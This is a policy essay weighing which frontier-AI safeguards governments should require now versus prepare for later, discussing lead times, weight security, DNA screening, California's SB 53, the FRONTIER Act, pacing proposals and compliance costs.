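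A lead time counts as long if too much harm would happen before the safeguard worked. In the earlier worked example, where harm spreads evenly over two years, waiting for a specific safeguard is better than building the general one now only if the specific one takes less than about fourteen and a half months. If tests gave six months' warning, that limit would rise to about twenty months. If there were no warning but the general safeguard had a co-benefit of 20, the limit would fall to about four months. A regulator therefore needs some idea of how much warning there will be, as well as the construction time, to sort duties.

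The lead time for a legal duty also includes the time it takes to make the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a law Congress passed in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

The FRONTIER Act also shows how slow legislating can be. Its sponsors published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it had not had a hearing by mid-September. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses. If Congress starts writing the law only after the hazard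 appears, a safeguard that takes three months to build can easily arrive two years late.

Legislators can avoid part of this delay by passing a duty in advance that takes effect only if a model crosses a stated threshold, such as giving novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Winter and Bullock suggest such conditional rules as one way to keep AI regulation flexible, since rigid rules written early may be badly aimed or soon go out of date. A conditional duty also costs companies little if no model crosses the threshold.

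But a conditional duty depends on a test that both sides accept. The Institute for Security and Technology objects to a proposed federal framework, arguing that there are no agreed methods for measuring dangerous ability in cyber, biology or loss of control. Under the proposal, a government body would develop the methods later with the companies it tests. This is a serious objection to relying on capability thresholds now, and also a reason to build the government's testing capacity early, since that work helps against every hazard and takes years.

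The ability to shut down a model completely is a general safeguard that is quick to use. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this requirement among the provisions that lawmakers later dropped, after critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. For a model on the developer's own servers, a written shutdown plan and regular tests would be enough. But developers cannot shut down copies that other people have already downloaded, whatever the law requires.

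### Three safeguards under the rule

Regulators have a strong reason to require weight security early, because it helps against several hazards and its higher levels take years to build. They could require ordinary protection now. For the highest level, they could require companies to start work on secure buildings and staff vetting, which take longest. The government should probably share the cost of that work, because protection at the highest level is a poor investment for the company.

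SB 53 is much weaker than this. It requires a plan for protecting unreleased weights but sets no minimum, so a company can comply by following an unambitious plan. Winter and Bullock recommend only voluntary standards for weight security, though they want them to cover the whole supply chain. Voluntary standards help a company that wants to know what to build, but they do less for one whose managers put speed ahead of security, as some OpenAI employees concluded theirs did. A regulator that didn't want to prescribe technical measures could make developers state which of RAND's five kinds of attacker they can withstand, and have an auditor check.

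A biological classifier covers only one hazard, and the time needed to build it depends on what the developer already has. OpenAI's move from biology to cyber suggests that a developer already monitoring for one hazard can add a classifier for another fairly quickly, so regulators can wait for evidence of the capability before requiring one. A developer with no monitoring system might need more than a year, and should at least have its logging, account controls and expert contacts ready beforehand.

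The leading companies may no longer be waiting for proof of a hazard. OpenAI already applies stronger biological safeguards as a precaution, without clear evidence that its models need them. Regulators would have to decide whether a company's precaution should trigger a legal duty. If it did, companies would have a reason not to take precautions, so a threshold based on outside testing would be safer.

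DNA synthesis screening is also specific to biology but has a long lead time, mainly because Congress has to act. Under the rule, the government would prepare for screening or fund it, for example by paying for screening tools that small DNA suppliers could use or passing a law that gives them a year to comply. This is probably too cautious, because screening also stops people who plan an attack without AI. A government may therefore have good reason to require it now even if it expects no harm from the AI hazard.

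That exception shows a limit of the rule, which is based only on scope and lead time. A regulator would also need to weigh the size of the harm, the price of the safeguard and its value without AI. A general safeguard with a long lead time can still be too expensive, and a narrow one can be worth buying early if it prevents a large enough harm.

### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock defend early preparation on somewhat different grounds. They accept that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody can say what abilities such systems would have. They also expect that governments will have to oversee any technology with major military uses, and that building the institutions to do it well takes years. They therefore argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and build up their ability to regulate, a strategy they call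 "radical optionality".

In practice, preparing for unknown hazards means reporting duties, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and rules that officials can update. It would also mean paying enough to recruit people who understand the technology. Bullock (2026) argues that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, shows what such spending can achieve.

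The strategy is radical because Winter and Bullock think governments should commit almost unlimited money and political effort. In their view, even a small chance of improving so large a transition would justify that commitment. They would accept a 95% chance that the money for a given measure is wasted.

This argument doesn't help a government choose between safeguards. If a 5% chance of some benefit justifies any realistic expense, there is no reason to prefer a good testing laboratory to a mediocre one, or either of them to DNA screening. Governments have to choose, because they have a limited number of capable officials however much money they spend. Winter and Bullock reject the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite loss justifies banning AI, partly because the benefits might be just as large, and the same caution should apply to their own calculation.

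Their more modest claim, that preparation preserves an option at a cost that falls mostly on taxpayers, is stronger. They acknowledge that most of the preparation would be redundant if AI progress stalled, so they do not call it no-regret in the strict sense. A team that can test models in secret and a secure channel for incident reports would be useful in many futures, and neither is easy to assemble in a month.

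However, some of their own evidence supports waiting. They warn that technology rules tend to be hard to change once adopted. In 1992, for example, Congress regulated home copying of music, and personal computers soon made the law mostly obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

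SB 53 avoids that mistake by basing its thresholds on computation and revenue instead of cost, but these thresholds can also go out of date. The state's technology department must recommend changes every year, and the legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials adjust the thresholds themselves, according to Restrepo. That would be quicker, but it would give more power to unelected officials.

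### Who might misuse the new powers?

Bullock concedes that, to a libertarian, his proposal may look like giving the government powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them. He can't promise that officials will never abuse those powers. But he argues that the public may one day suddenly demand regulation, and that companies would then be better off with a government that knows what it is doing.

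A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the Federal Trade Commission, which has long acted as the country's main technology regulator, is no longer independent of the president. If American agencies will work this way, the expertise one administration builds could disappear under the next, or serve its political aims.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that plans to control AI ignore the need to control the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out.

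The danger of officials misusing a power depends greatly on what the power is. An official who receives an incident report might leak trade secrets, and SB 53 tries to limit that risk by keeping the reports out of public records and letting companies redact published documents. An official who can block a model's release or stop its training could favour one company over another, or punish a developer for its politics. So the objection is fairly weak against reporting duties and much stronger against licences. It also supports the earlier suggestion that private organisations should verify developers' claims.

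The laws exempt most small firms. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has not trained a frontier model, so SB 53 imposes no duties on it. A small company that does train one must report incidents and publish basic facts, but it doesn't have to write a full framework until its revenue passes $500 million. Le Pogam's complaint about who writes the rules still applies, since incumbents could lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Exempting small developers also leaves a gap. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies may later build models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that another law may then be needed.

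### The case for costly duties now

Tokson rejects the idea of preparing first and regulating later. Because many AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something similar at 10% or more, he considers substantial regulation better than even a flexible wait-and-see policy. He was writing in 2024 in support of SB 1047, which he called a small step in the right direction. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, which he was arguing against, holds that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. He replies that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law.

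He is right that governments regulate under uncertainty all the time, but maximin supports a costly duty only if the duty improves the worst outcome. Winter and Bullock doubt that it would, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states and a delay might postpone an AI system that could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A regulator who accepts maximin still has to judge which policy has the least bad worst case, and the two sides disagree about that.

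The most detailed plan for costly duties comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four ways for the US government to control how quickly companies reach new levels of capability:

1. Pause improvements to frontier models for a time, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
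2. Make companies spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety work that they publish.
3. Let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, and have independent assessors decide whether each company stays below it.

The second option leaves at most 5% for everything else, including work on more capable models. Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off other research as safety work, since rivals could read the results. The fourth option is the group's ideal but the hardest to carry out. One example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below it for a year would still create a total risk of about 11%.

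Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose pacing almost immediately, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. If they are right, a pause is a general safeguard with a short lead time, and under the sorting rule regulators should plan for a pause rather than impose one immediately. The network of assessors in the fourth option would take much longer to build, so work on it should start early. Waiting to pause is safe only if officials would notice the danger in time, and automated AI research could leave them very little time.

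The group also answers the objection about authoritarian states, arguing that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer research methods to steal, so China would slow down too. The accusations of large-scale distillation make this plausible, but the effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a position between these plans. The head of Anthropic considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but wants the law to slow development enough for safety work to keep up. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles:

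- Developers would assess a model's risks when training starts and before they use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government bodies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large improvement in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one.
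- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security standards.

Most of this fits the sorting rule. Risk assessments, auditors and embedded evaluators are general and take time to establish, while the waiting period and the final principle depend on a measured capability. Amodei goes well beyond radical optionality because he would let authorities stop work inside a company.

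His company would gain if the rules burdened its rivals more, so his support for regulation isn't disinterested. But he wants states to be able to set stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would have asked for limits on state rules and for legal immunity if it complied.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A permanent ban would prevent harm from any hazard that requires such a system, but it would also give up every benefit those systems could bring. That makes it the opposite of a no-regret measure, and only a very pessimistic view of the risk could justify it.

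### Do early duties cost innovation little?

Winter and Bullock argue that their measures would place a negligible burden on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned. By their account, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but no affected company objected to the basic idea during the public consultation. Some companies have since asked for mandatory audits.

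This is decent evidence that reporting is cheap. Publishing frameworks is probably cheap too, because the leading companies were already writing them. But the people making this claim also advocate the policy, and nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of what these laws cost. A large company may also accept a rule because it can afford to comply more easily than its rivals.

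The no-regret claim becomes less convincing as the duties become stricter. Winter and Bullock themselves say that audits are more burdensome than reports. According to thezvi, companies that promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully done so, partly because protecting their intellectual property makes such access expensive and inconvenient. RAND expected its higher security levels for model weights to significantly reduce convenience and efficiency.

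Waiting periods burden developers even more. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, a delay Amodei called "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He proposes a legally required wait of roughly nine to thirteen weeks, but this isn't directly comparable to the training delay because a company could still sell a new model during the wait and use it for safety research. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of only 14 days.

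A delay also puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must delay too. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic was holding back. A law would stop rivals from using the delay to get ahead, at least within the United States. The public would still have to wait weeks longer for a useful model.

Overlapping laws also raise compliance costs because a developer may have to report the same incident to several governments in different forms. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to accept a federal report in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would bring the state frontier laws under federal control. Saxena reports that the sponsors' wider package would also put a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models.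 That would save companies money, but it would reduce protection if the federal duties turned out to be weaker.

SB 53 is cheap to comply with partly because each company writes the plan it has to follow, and a company can meet the security requirement without improving its security. A minimum standard set by a regulator would reduce more risk but cost companies more. Legislators could find out how much more by starting with audits at a few of the biggest companies and requiring the auditors to record the staff time, the delays and the faults they find.
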